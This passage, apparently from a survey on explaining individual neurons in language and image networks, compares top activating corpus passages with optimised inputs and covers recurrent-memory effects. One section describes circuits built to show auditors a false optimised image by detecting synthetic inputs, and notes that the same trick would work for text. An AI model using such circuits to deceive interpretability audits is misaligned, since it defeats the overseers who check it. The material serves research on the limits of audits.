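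They also found evidence that some neurons have a consistent meaning. They divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Five values in random order would rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time. In any single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs passed this test. Only 1.9% passed in all four corpora, or about 13,000 of the pairs formed by 768 neurons and 915 words, but fewer than one in ten million would pass if the orders were random and independent. These relationships hold across very different kinds of text, but they are hard to find from a list of ten sentences.

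It is uncertain how far this applies to recurrent networks. Imaginet was trained only on captions, so changing the corpus would mean giving it text unlike its training data. The clustering of similar sentences could still mislead a researcher, because captions about pizza probably produce similar hidden states. However, a GRU has a separate gate for each coordinate, which gives its neurons a special status that random directions lack. An easy test would be to compute the top contexts of random mixtures of Imaginet's hidden units and ask people who do not know the source whether they see a pattern.

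### Checks that use real text

Several of these problems can be remedied without giving up corpus search. The most obvious remedy is to search more than one corpus, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. It is better to keep a separate list of top sentences for each corpus than to merge the lists. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other, so a merged top ten would have come entirely from one corpus.

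Using several corpora can also reveal how unreliable a verdict is. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features in two transformers. One language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and another used the description to predict activations on other text. They repeated this with the Pile, a second collection of general web text called C4, Wikipedia and computer code. To measure stability they used the intraclass correlation,

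ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where the first variance comes from lasting differences between features and the second from changes in the same feature's score. A value below 0.5 counts as poor. When the corpus changed, the ICC for the correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.03 in the smaller model and 0.16 in the larger one.

Some of this instability could reflect real differences between the corpora, since a feature may respond only to code. But the scores also varied between the Pile and C4, which are similar kinds of text, and between random draws from the same corpus. Average scores over all features hardly changed, so researchers can see the instability only by comparing individual features. Each corpus sample had only 320,000 tokens, and larger samples might give steadier scores. Kádár and colleagues' collection of captions was even smaller, so similar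 caution applies to their lists.

#### Looking below the top

A second remedy is to include passages from the whole range of activations. The test with fifths does this, as does Kádár and colleagues' mutual-information measure. The simplest version for a reader is a list with a few passages from each activation level. If the passages with the highest activations are about horse racing and the middle ones are about motorcycles, the list shows both. It also shows whether the theme weakens gradually or gives way to something unrelated.

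Passages with low activations also help with the grammar problem. If a neuron stays inactive on hundreds of sentences that contain a preposition, a determiner and a noun, that construction cannot be enough to activate it. But these passages cannot show whether the construction is necessary. Testing that requires text in which the right words occur without the construction, and normal sentences may not provide any.

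#### Editing real passages

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, combined edits with a prediction test. They worked on a six-layer transformer whose design discourages many neurons from being active at once. For each neuron, their program took half of the top 20 passages from the training text and did the following:

1. Shorten the passage to the words needed for at least half of the original activation.
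2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a blank, and measure how much the activation falls.
3. Replace the important tokens with plausible alternatives from another language model, and keep each new passage that retains more than half of the activation.
4. Combine the results into a graph that records which tokens activate the neuron and which earlier tokens they require.

The third step goes beyond the corpus while keeping the text fairly natural. For the "race" unit, a language model might suggest replacing "horse" with "motorcycle", and running the network on the new text would show whether the unit still activates. This step helps less with the grammar problem, because a model that suggests plausible words will seldom produce an ungrammatical passage. A researcher would have to shuffle or delete words to get one.

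The graph predicts when a neuron will be active, so Foote and colleagues could test it on the other ten passages. The average F1 was 0.68 in the first layer and fell to 0.37 in the last. A table of tokens that had activated the neuron before scored 0.53 and 0.27 in the same layers. The edits therefore improved the predictions, but ten passages and their variants missed much of what neurons in the later layers do. Foote and colleagues also found a neuron whose graph fell into three unconnected parts, for phrases in Dutch, English and Swedish, so short lists of top passages can reveal unrelated triggers that never occur together.

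This test makes a high score easier to get, because the passages used to build the graph and those used to test it came from the same top 20. If all 20 were about horses, a graph with nothing about motorcycles could get a perfect score even if the neuron also responded to them. A test can detect a gap in the corpus only if its passages come from somewhere else.

#### Repeating a phrase

Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, used a different kind of edit on convolutional networks that read characters. They took the sentences with the highest average activation of a unit and split them into phrases, words and parts of words, which served as candidate concepts. Then they repeated each candidate until it was as long as an average sentence, as in "the ball the ball the ball", and recorded the unit's average activation. They chose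 the three candidates with the highest values as the unit's concepts, which for one unit were "legal", "law" and "legislative".

They had first tried replacing a candidate with meaningless characters and measuring the fall in activation, but this favoured long phrases. Removing "hit the ball" also removes "hit", so it usually causes a larger fall than removing "hit" alone, whichever word matters. Repeating each candidate to a fixed length avoids this bias. Kádár and colleagues' omission scores largely avoid it too, because each is calculated by removing one word.

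Nobody writes sentences like this, so the test gives up the main advantage of real text. Na and colleagues partly address this by also measuring how the units responded to their concepts in other forms. Repeated concepts produced the strongest response, but a single instance of a concept and ordinary sentences containing it also produced stronger responses than random sentences. Repetition therefore seems to amplify a real preference, at least in these networks. A recurrent network might behave differently, because each repetition changes the hidden state in which the network processes the next one.

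The test also cannot fill gaps in the corpus, because it takes every candidate from the top sentences. If "motorcycle" does not occur in those sentences, the program never tries it.

### Descriptions written by language models

Large transformers have too many neurons and features for people to read every list, so researchers now often give the top passages to a language model and ask for a description. The choice of passages matters as much for the model as for a human reader. *Neuronpedia*, a public website of such descriptions, relies on the very top passages. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares this approach with one that stores the 1,000 highest activations for each feature and draws 15 of them at random. In a corpus the size of Kádár and colleagues' captions, those 1,000 activations would cover the top 0.4% of tokens, whereas a top-20 list would cover less than 0.01%.

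Some of the prompts address the coverage problem directly. The one in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes some of the documents with the lowest activations as well as the highest. The describing model can then rule out properties that both groups share, such as being grammatical English.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) assume that one description of a neuron is often not enough. They collect passages that strongly activate the neuron from two corpora, one of chatbot conversations and one of web pages. A language model lists every condition that might explain these activations, and a clustering step groups the conditions by meaning. The program then rewrites each group's description several times, using feedback on how well the description predicts activations on other text. This raised the correlation between predicted and real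 activations by 0.05 to 0.10.

The method gave an average of 2.2 to 2.5 groups per neuron in two of the models and 4.5 to 5.5 in the third. These numbers depend partly on how the program forms groups, but a single label still seems to leave out a lot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on the diversity of the passages. Rewriting cannot recover a theme that is missing from both corpora.

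#### Testing the descriptions

Most of these projects test a description on passages that the describing model has not seen. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, gave a language model 20 passages for each neuron, ten that activated the neuron to varying degrees and ten that did not. The model had to tell the two groups apart using only a description of the contexts that activated the neuron most. It was right 60.5% of the time for neurons in an ordinary small transformer, where guessing would give 50%, and 86.6% of the time for neurons in a transformer that allows only eight neurons per layer to be active at once.

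The same model wrote and applied the descriptions in both cases, so poorly written descriptions are unlikely to explain the ordinary neurons' low score. More likely, the neurons' top contexts do not represent the other passages that activate them. But this does not hold for every dense network. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary neurons in larger models scored in about the same range as sparse-autoencoder features on a similar test.

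There is still no standard way to score a description of a neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats the score as a function of the network, the description and the test passages, and notes that papers use different functions without justifying the choice. Including the test passages is useful because a description can score well on captions and badly on novels.

#### Adding the effect on the output

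A neuron's top passages show what activates it but not what the network does as a result. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) therefore also describes neurons and features by their effect on the next word. One of its methods multiplies a feature's vector by the matrix that turns the network's state into word scores, and lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. The other sets the feature to a high value while the network runs on 32 random prompts, and lists the words whose scores change most.

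In one example, the passages that activated a feature were about business and competition, while the words it promoted were about war. Together they suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have made clear alone. *ADAG* (2026) similarly uses separate prompts for the text that activates a neuron and the continuations that it promotes or suppresses.

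Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether sentences written to fit a description of a neuron or feature activated it more than neutral sentences did. For neurons in one Llama model, descriptions from top passages passed 85.6% of the time, against 71.2% and 74% for the two output-based methods. Combining all three gave about the same result as the passages alone. The combination was more useful for predicting how a feature changes the text the model generates, where descriptions from top passages generally did worse than the output-based ones.

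They also tested whether a corpus can miss a feature's triggers completely. They selected 1,850 sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active on the text Neuronpedia used, and built prompts from the words associated with each feature's effect on the output. The prompts activated 62% of the features in one part of the network and 9.1% in another. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was a single word after the marker that begins a text. Such prompts are hardly normal text, and the features that stayed inactive may have no trigger. Still, the result shows that some input may activate a feature even if nothing in a large corpus does.

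The first of these methods is easy to apply to the hidden units of Imaginet's textual pathway. A hidden unit's output weights show which next words it promotes directly. If a unit has an activation of 0.9 and its weight for "down" is 2, it adds 1.8 to the score of "down". This makes the odds of "down" against a word with a weight of zero about six times higher. A researcher could use these weights to check whether the unit for vehicles and verbs of transport helps to predict words like "down" or "on". The weights do not capture the unit's influence on later hidden states, but reading them requires no corpus. The visual pathway's output weights are harder to interpret because its output units have no labels.

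## Whether optimised inputs explain behaviour on real sentences

A corpus can lack some of the inputs that activate a neuron, and an optimiser can find them. But an input that nobody would write may activate the neuron for reasons that don't apply when the network reads ordinary sentences.

### Activations that no word can produce

The widest gap between optimised and real inputs comes from BERT, a transformer. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 77 of the 768 neurons in each of BERT's 12 layers, 924 in total. They optimised a single position in each input, between the markers that BERT places at the start and end of a text. They used gradient ascent to adjust a vector with one entry for each of the 30,522 items in BERT's vocabulary, and did nothing to push it towards a single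 word. For comparison, they ran every vocabulary item through BERT on its own and noted which one activated each neuron most.

The optimised inputs reached a mean activation of 42.5, while the best real words reached 1.28, about 3% as much. The optimised vectors were only about 1.3 times as long as the best words' embeddings, so length does not explain the difference. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.124 with their nearest word. For comparison, "sofa" has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised vector was not the word that activated the neuron most, so a list of nearest words would have been misleading.

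Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words are not a faithful explanation of single neurons, because words elicit only a small part of what a neuron can do. They also criticise the Gumbel-softmax on these grounds, because it forces the search to end at words.

No text can produce these optimised vectors, because BERT looks up each word's embedding in a fixed table that doesn't contain them. Suppose that a neuron's activation is x + 30y, where x and y are coordinates in the embedding space, and that y is zero for every word. On text, the neuron depends only on x, and might separate food words from all others perfectly. Gradient ascent would still increase y thirty times as fast as x and end at a vector that has almost nothing to do with food.

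Geometry also accounts for much of the gap. If 30,522 words pointed in random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the one closest to an arbitrary vector would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. If a neuron's activation were the dot product of the input with a fixed vector, then with the cosine and vector lengths from the study, the best word could reach at most about 10% of the optimised activation. Real embeddings are not random and BERT is far from linear, but a large gap is likely for almost any target that does not point at a word. The 3% figure is therefore good evidence that BERT's neurons are not single-word detectors, but much weaker evidence that words are a poor guide to what the neurons do on text. It also covers only one-word inputs, and some phrases may activate a neuron far more than any single word.

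Another experiment tested whether free optimisation can find words. For each of 100 target words, Baeumel and colleagues picked the neurons that the word activated most relative to each neuron's best word, then optimised an input to maximise the group's average activation. With groups of 10 neurons, the nearest word was never the target. With 250, it was the target 67% of the time. With 450, the optimised input activated the group only 1.7 times as strongly as the target word did. The result shows that free optimisation can end near real words if its objective is specific enough, although selecting neurons by their response to a word makes that word easier to recover.

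Baeumel and colleagues accept that the vectors for single neurons may be adversarial, exploiting a part of the input space where the network's behaviour is arbitrary. They suggest adding a term that pulls the input towards real words, similar to EPO's fluency penalty, which favours natural text.

The hidden units of a GRU saturate, which limits how large such a gap can be, so in Imaginet the problem mainly affects the output units.

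### Prediction tests with people

Researchers working on image networks have directly tested whether real or optimised inputs are more useful. They measured how well people could predict a unit's activation after seeing one kind or the other.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied units in Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on photographs. Each unit was a feature map, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. One was among the photographs that activated the unit most and the other among those that activated it least, which made the task as easy as possible. The synthetic reference images were made with a popular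 method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017, which includes several measures to make the images look less noisy.

| Experiment | References for each unit | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | One strongest | 65% | 73% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and participants in the first experiment who saw no reference images scored close to that, so synthetic images helped, but natural ones helped more. People were also more confident with natural images and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing units that looked especially interpretable made no significant difference.

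Natural reference images may have an unfair advantage when the test images are natural too, because a participant might pick the photograph that looks more like the references without understanding what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues answer that an explanation is meant to show how units behave on natural images. That is a fair answer if the goal is to predict behaviour on ordinary inputs, but it leaves open whether synthetic images would be the better guide to unusual ones.

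The same group then tested the main argument for optimisation, that it isolates what causes a response. Photographs of dogs that activate a unit usually contain both eyes and faces, so they may not show which of the two matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch covered. The patch was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible in one version and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the version with the higher activation. Anyone who understood the cause of the response should have known which patch mattered.

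Each condition had 50 online participants, who saw nine reference images or none. They were right 67% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no images, a significant difference. But accuracy was between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the important region. Synthetic images had no significant advantage over any of these.

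Always choosing the version in which the main object stayed visible would have scored 63%, so none of the references helped much beyond common sense. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the participants' scores, because the two first authors scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher on the same task. The square that hid part of each image had a fixed size, so it may often have failed to cover exactly the part that mattered. Even so, if optimised images isolate causes in a way that people can use, they should have helped participants more than photographs did.

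#### A better optimiser

These results might reflect a weakness of the 2017 method rather than of optimisation in general. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MACO. An image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position (its phase). MACO fixes the strengths at their average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases. This prevents the fine-grained noise that otherwise fills the optimised images for large modern networks.

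Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people for a similar occlusion test and analysed data from 174, after excluding those who scored significantly below chance. Each person judged images for 19 classes in three networks. The older method did not improve scores significantly compared with showing no images, but both versions of MACO did. The unmasked version, which showed the whole image, multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. The masked version, which hid the parts that mattered least, doubled the odds. If people were right 60% of the time without images, doubling the odds would raise that to 75%.

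Better optimisation can therefore produce images that help people. But the study did not test natural reference images, so it does not overturn the earlier comparison. It also covered only output units, which stand for classes such as "peacock" and "broccoli", while the earlier tests covered units inside the network.

Fel and colleagues also found a trade-off between an image's class score and how natural it looks. MACO crops the image at random and adds noise during optimisation. Without these steps, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like real photographs of the class.

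### What carries over to text

The image results give some reason to expect that real sentences would also do better than optimised strings. The synthetic images did worse than real ones despite years of work on making them look natural, and Poerner and colleagues' strings had no fluency term. A real caption also shows how words combine, which would matter for units like the one for possessives.

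But people can scan nine photographs in a few seconds, whereas nine captions contain about ninety words, most of them irrelevant to the neuron. An optimised string such as "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" conveys its theme almost at once. For a unit that responds to a topic, the string might be at least as useful as a list of captions.

Neither Baeumel et al. nor Thompson et al. report a test in which people used the two kinds of input to predict a text neuron's activation. Cardoso et al.'s raters and Bolukbasi et al.'s annotators judged patterns in the inputs but did not predict activations.

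Imaginet would suit such a test. One group of participants could see the top nine captions for a unit, another could see nine optimised strings from different random starts, and a third could see nothing. Each person would then choose which of two new captions activates the unit more. The experiment would need about 170 judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of 92% against 82%, and about 740 for 67% against 60%. Both figures assume independent judgements, so a real study should collect more, from many people and units.

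The choice of test captions would matter too. If one caption is about pizza and the other about skiing, a person can answer correctly from the topic alone. Pairs such as "a dog eating a pizza" and "a dog eyeing a pizza" would show whether the references convey anything more specific than the topic.

### Different routes to the same activation

Human tests measure whether an input helps, but not why. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined the network's intermediate units instead. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. If it produces the same output through mostly different units, it may explain little about how the network processes the photographs.

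They tested this on the output units of Inception V1, where each unit's class is known. For every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations of two images and rescaled it:

score = (s_synthetic − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, s_different is the average for photographs of different classes, and s_synthetic is the average for a synthetic image and photographs of its class. A score of 1 means the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

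The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues consider differences in the earliest layers acceptable, since those layers respond to simple features such as edges. But the score was also low in middle layers that are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

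The conclusion may be somewhat too strong. All photographs share some general features, such as typical lighting and backgrounds, and s_different includes these similarities. A synthetic image could share real cat features with the photographs and still score near 0 because it lacks those general features. The check shows that the overall patterns of activation differ, but not that they have nothing relevant in common.

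A similar check would be easy for Imaginet's output units, whose only intermediate layer is the hidden state. For visual unit 315, a researcher could compare the final hidden state after the optimised food string with those after captions about pizza and captions about other things. If the string's state were no closer to those of the pizza captions than to the others, the string would be producing its high score in a different way from the pizza captions.

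#### A network built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the two routes can separate completely. They built a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimised image shows a doughnut. It combines an existing feather unit F and an existing doughnut unit D with a classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

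B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When every output unit had such a circuit, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needs no classifier, because optimised images activate units far more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero up to the highest activation that photographs produce. Above that level, the added units steer the optimiser towards an image the researchers chose. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same optimised image, while accuracy on photographs did not change. The gap that Baeumel and colleagues found in BERT would be more than large enough for the same method.

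Ordinary training is unlikely to produce circuits like these. They matter mainly because somebody could use them to deceive an auditor, and because they show that a unit's optimised input need not match its behaviour on real data. Geirhos and colleagues also cite work showing that natural examples can be manipulated, so corpus search can be deceived too.

#### What the impossibility result proves

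Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on what optimised inputs can guarantee. Let f be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a perfect optimiser finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, and their values f_max and f_min. The proof concerns how well anyone can then predict f(x) for another input x.

Always guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for f(x) gives an error of at most half the range. The theorem states that if f is known only to be a neural network, no rule based on the two extreme inputs and their values can guarantee a smaller error. A second theorem shows that no such rule can even guarantee a correct answer to whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

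Two neurons could both have their maximum at "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" and their minimum at a second shared string. One might respond to every caption about food, and the other only to the exact string that maximises it. Their optimised inputs would be identical, even though the neurons would behave differently on nearly every food caption.

Guarantees require strong extra knowledge, for instance that f is a straight-line function of a single number. Knowing a tight enough limit on how quickly the activation can change with the input also helps with the second question.

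This worst-case result shows that misleading networks exist, not that training usually produces them. Geirhos and colleagues say that optimised images can be useful, and the participants who scored 82% with synthetic images evidently learned something from them. The best and worst passages in a corpus do not determine the activation on a new sentence either. However, corpus search records the activation on every passage it reads, so a researcher can check a hypothesis against thousands of ordinary sentences. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised inputs to explore, not to confirm, and always combining them with real examples.

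### Rare words and recognisable activations

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) give evidence that language models process optimised text differently from natural text. Rather than trying to activate a neuron, they took a natural prompt and used GCG to find another prompt that led the model to similar continuations. One such prompt began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles", although the original was about Tom playing in the grass. They studied 17 public transformers with up to 3 billion parameters and a small one that they trained on children's stories.

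For the two models whose training text Melamed and colleagues could examine, the optimised prompts relied more than the natural ones on words that are rare in that text. They also used the vocabulary more evenly. On a scale where 1 means all tokens are equally common, the story model's optimised prompts scored 0.90 and its natural prompts 0.71. The researchers suggest that training may leave the embeddings of rare tokens poorly adjusted, which gives the optimiser a stronger signal from these tokens.

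Imaginet's optimised strings include "sandwhich", "propelleor" and "motocycles", misspellings that are probably rare in the captions. If a word appears only a few times in training, its embedding may stay close to its random starting values, and some of its effect on a neuron may be accidental. A researcher could test this by replacing each misspelling with the correct word and comparing the activations. If the score for visual unit 315 falls a lot with "sandwich", part of the optimiser's advantage comes from the misspelling's particular embedding.

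Melamed and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones using the model's activations at the last token. For each layer, they used only the few coordinates whose averages differed most between the two kinds of prompt. The classifiers were highly accurate, but accuracy was near chance when both sets of prompts were natural. The classifier in the misleading circuit would therefore probably be easy to build for text too.

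Although optimised prompts are recognisable, they appear to work partly in the same way as natural ones. Melamed and colleagues found that, in most layers, setting the most distinctive coordinates to zero changed the model's predictions about as much for natural prompts as for optimised ones. The two kinds of prompt also became more alike again in the last few layers, where the model forms its prediction. Both depended heavily on a single token, often the final punctuation mark, so many of the odd words in an optimised prompt may hardly affect the result.

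### Inputs that are only slightly unusual

The objections so far apply most strongly to vectors that match no word and to strings of gibberish. Thompson and colleagues defend optimisation by arguing that researchers should know how a model reacts to text slightly outside its usual range, because real users write things that differ from the training data, sometimes to mislead the model.

The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B also fires on misspellings such as "exmaple", "Exsample" and "For exampl,", and even on "exam" and "ple" on separate lines. A misspelling usually splits into different tokens from the correct word, so the neuron is probably not just detecting one token. It seems to respond to something closer to the idea of introducing an example, which would also explain why it fires on the Spanish word "ejemplo".

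If the finding from the optimised input also holds for real sentences, the neuron should still be active when a writer misspells "for example" in an otherwise normal paragraph. Anyone can test this by introducing the error into a few hundred real passages.

The misspellings "exmaple" and "sandwhich" may have different causes. The Pythia neuron responds to "example" and several misspellings of it, which suggests that the model has learned to treat them alike. There is no such evidence yet for "sandwhich". A caption model is trained on few misspellings and may never have learned to connect the word with "sandwich".

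Even for the "example" neuron, the explanation "it responds to examples" covers only part of its behaviour. Thompson and colleagues report that activations above 5 almost always come from phrases about examples, but that many other prompts produce activations up to 5. An optimiser that maximises activation soon moves past this lower range. If most of the neuron's activations on ordinary text fall below 5, the explanation could be wrong for most of the sentences that activate it, even if it is correct for the strongest inputs.

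## How the network's memory affects both methods

Corpus search records the token where a neuron's activation peaks, but in a recurrent network an earlier word may have caused most of that activation. Gradient ascent has a related problem, because the input it finds depends on the initial state of the network's memory and on how many words the optimiser is allowed to use.

### How a peak can come after its cause

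Applying the GRU update repeatedly from an empty state gives

h_t = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + … + w_t c_t, with w_s = z_s (1 − z_(s+1)) … (1 − z_t)

where z and c are the update gate and candidate of a single neuron. The weight w_s is the share of the candidate from token s that remains at token t.

Suppose a word sets a unit to 1, and the unit's update gate is 0.1 and its candidate value is 0 at every later token. Over the next four tokens, the unit's value is 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. If 0.66 is high for this unit, the fourth token can enter the unit's top-K list, but a three-word window at that token doesn't include the word that set the unit.

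In this example the trigger would rank higher than the later words, so the list would probably contain it too. The peak moves to a later word if the words after the trigger push the activation up slightly. For instance, if the trigger raises the unit from 0 to 0.6, and the next four tokens each have a gate of 0.1 and a candidate of 1, the activation climbs to 0.64, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.74. Of the final 0.74, 0.39 comes from the trigger and 0.10 from the last word. A researcher who keeps only the highest position in each sentence, to avoid near-duplicates, would discard the trigger and keep the last word.

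The weights measure only an earlier word's direct effect. The word can also change the gates and candidates at later tokens through the other units, so it may matter even if its own weight has shrunk almost to zero.

### Carry-over units in Imaginet

Kádár and colleagues found signs of this in the visual pathway. One unit was among the most useful for predicting that the current word is the object of a preposition, but all the contexts they print for it end in "of", as in "several bunches of" and "has trays of". The object comes after "of", so they infer that the unit carries information about "of" over to the next word.

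The inference is plausible but uncertain. The units were chosen by the absolute size of the classifier's weights, so this unit's weight could be negative. A high activation at "of" would then correctly count against the label, because "of" is a preposition and not an object, and no activation would need to carry over from an earlier word. The evidence is slightly better for a unit that helps to predict the second item in a pair. Four of its five printed contexts end in "and", but the other is "furniture and a", which shows that the activation can still be high one word later.

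They also plotted activations word by word for captions that strongly activated a unit. Some units that respond to a topic stayed active from the topical word to the end of the caption, where the visual pathway makes its prediction.

A food unit had a less simple pattern of activation, which rose modestly at "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose again at "plate" and "with", and peaked at "potatoes". All of its top 20 five-word contexts contain several food items, as in "vegetables and meat with chopsticks", so the unit seems to respond to food that accompanies other food. But a five-word window ending at the peak would be "on a plate with potatoes", which omits "broccoli". The plot alone also doesn't show that "broccoli" contributed to the peak, since "potatoes" might produce the same peak after any opening.

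A short window probably hides more in the visual pathway than in the textual one. When Kádár and his co-authors removed single words from captions, words near the end affected the textual pathway's final state most. In the visual pathway, words at the beginning also mattered a good deal, perhaps because captions tend to name the main objects first.

### Shortening the context

A researcher can find out how far back the cause lies by rerunning each hit with less and less text before it:

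1. Run the sentence from its beginning and record the activation at the peak token.
2. Delete the first word, run the rest from an empty hidden state, and record the activation at the same token.
3. Repeat until only the peak token remains.
4. Note which deletions make the activation fall.

Here is how the results might look for the food unit, with invented numbers:

| Text | Activation at "potatoes" |
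|---|---|
| some broccoli on a plate with potatoes | 0.90 |
| broccoli on a plate with potatoes | 0.89 |
| on a plate with potatoes | 0.55 |
| a plate with potatoes | 0.54 |
| plate with potatoes | 0.52 |
| with potatoes | 0.41 |
| potatoes | 0.40 |

Removing "broccoli" lowers the activation by 0.34 and removing "plate" lowers it by 0.11, while removing the other words makes little difference. The researcher should therefore print at least six words for this hit.

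The test takes little compute. For a ten-word caption with its peak at the end, it requires processing 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 tokens. Testing the top 20 hits for all 1,024 units of a pathway takes about 1.1 million tokens, less than a fifth of the tokens in one pass through the training captions.

Deleting words from the start of a caption can mislead in two ways. If either of two words is enough to activate the unit, deleting the first changes nothing, so only the second appears to matter. The shortened caption may also begin in the middle of a phrase, such as "on a plate". Captions rarely begin this way, so the activation might fall because of the odd beginning. Replacing "broccoli" with "forks" and leaving the other words in place avoids this problem and keeps the caption the same length.

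Gate values help show which units most need the test. Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each LSTM gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) plots similar statistics for a GRU. The paper cautions that such statistics are hard to interpret, though they may indicate which units act as memory. In a GRU of the kind used here, a unit whose update gate stays at or below 0.1 keeps at least 53% of its value over six tokens, so a three-word window is probably too short for it.

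Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, measured the memory of whole character-level networks. They trained separate decoders to recover earlier inputs from the recurrent state. If a decoder can recover the input from ten steps ago, the state still contains information about it. A successful recovery doesn't show which units hold the information or whether it affects the network's output, so this method cannot replace the shortening test for a single neuron.

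### Where the optimiser starts and how far it can reach

For a recurrent network, the optimiser maximises f(X, h_0), where h_0 is the hidden state before the first optimised word. This state is usually empty, as at the beginning of a text. The words that most activate the neuron from an empty state may not do so in the middle of a sentence.

A search by Lopes suggests that the network's starting state can strongly affect which passages match a query. Lopes took the phrase "Toy Story" from a film review and searched the training reviews for two-word passages that left the LSTM with similar activations. The closest matches were "In 1988", "In an" and "Awful Movie". These and most of the matches for another query were the opening words of reviews. Lopes suspects that this happened because the query had no text before it, whereas passages from the middle of a review did. Two queries are weak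 evidence, but the results are consistent with the presence of earlier text changing the activations more than the meaning of the current words does.

Lopes proposes optimising words between a fixed prefix and suffix. In a recurrent network, the program can run the prefix once and save the resulting state as h_0, so the prefix takes very little computation. The researcher can then compare the best words after "a plate of broccoli with" and after "a man riding a". If these words differ a lot, no single optimised string describes the neuron.

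If a prefix has already raised a unit to 0.9, the unit will still be at 0.53 after any five words with a gate of 0.1 and a candidate of 0. The optimiser may then return words that only preserve some of the unit's earlier activation, so the researcher should compare the final activation with the value before the first optimised word. Optimising h_0 as well would be worse, since the result could be a state that no text produces.

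The length of the input matters just as much. A unit that starts from an empty state and whose gate stays at 0.1 can reach at most 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41 after five words and 0.88 after twenty. The optimiser can exceed this limit only if some words open the gate. A five-word input also cannot reveal that a neuron activates at a closing bracket only when the opening bracket came twenty words earlier.

Even when the input is long enough to contain a long-range dependency, gradient ascent may not find it easily. Along the direct route, the gradient for an earlier word is multiplied by 1 − z at every later token, where z is the gate value. With gates of 0.5, twenty steps reduce it to about a millionth. Other routes through the network may carry a stronger signal, but if none do, the early words will barely change from their random starting values. A researcher could mistake these nearly random words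 for part of what the neuron responds to.

Scores for inputs of different lengths are not comparable. If the score is the highest activation anywhere in the input, the best ten-word input always scores at least as high as the best five-word one, because it can begin with the same five words. This does not hold if the score is the activation after the last word. Length matters especially in LSTMs, because the value of a cell that starts at zero can grow by up to 1 with each word, so a twenty-word input can in principle push it to nearly 20 and a five-word input only to nearly 5.

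#### An open question about the Imaginet comparison

Poerner and colleagues compared five-word strings from both methods. They do not say in the paper whether they ran each corpus string on its own from an empty state or measured its activation within the full caption. The code they said they would release should show which they did.

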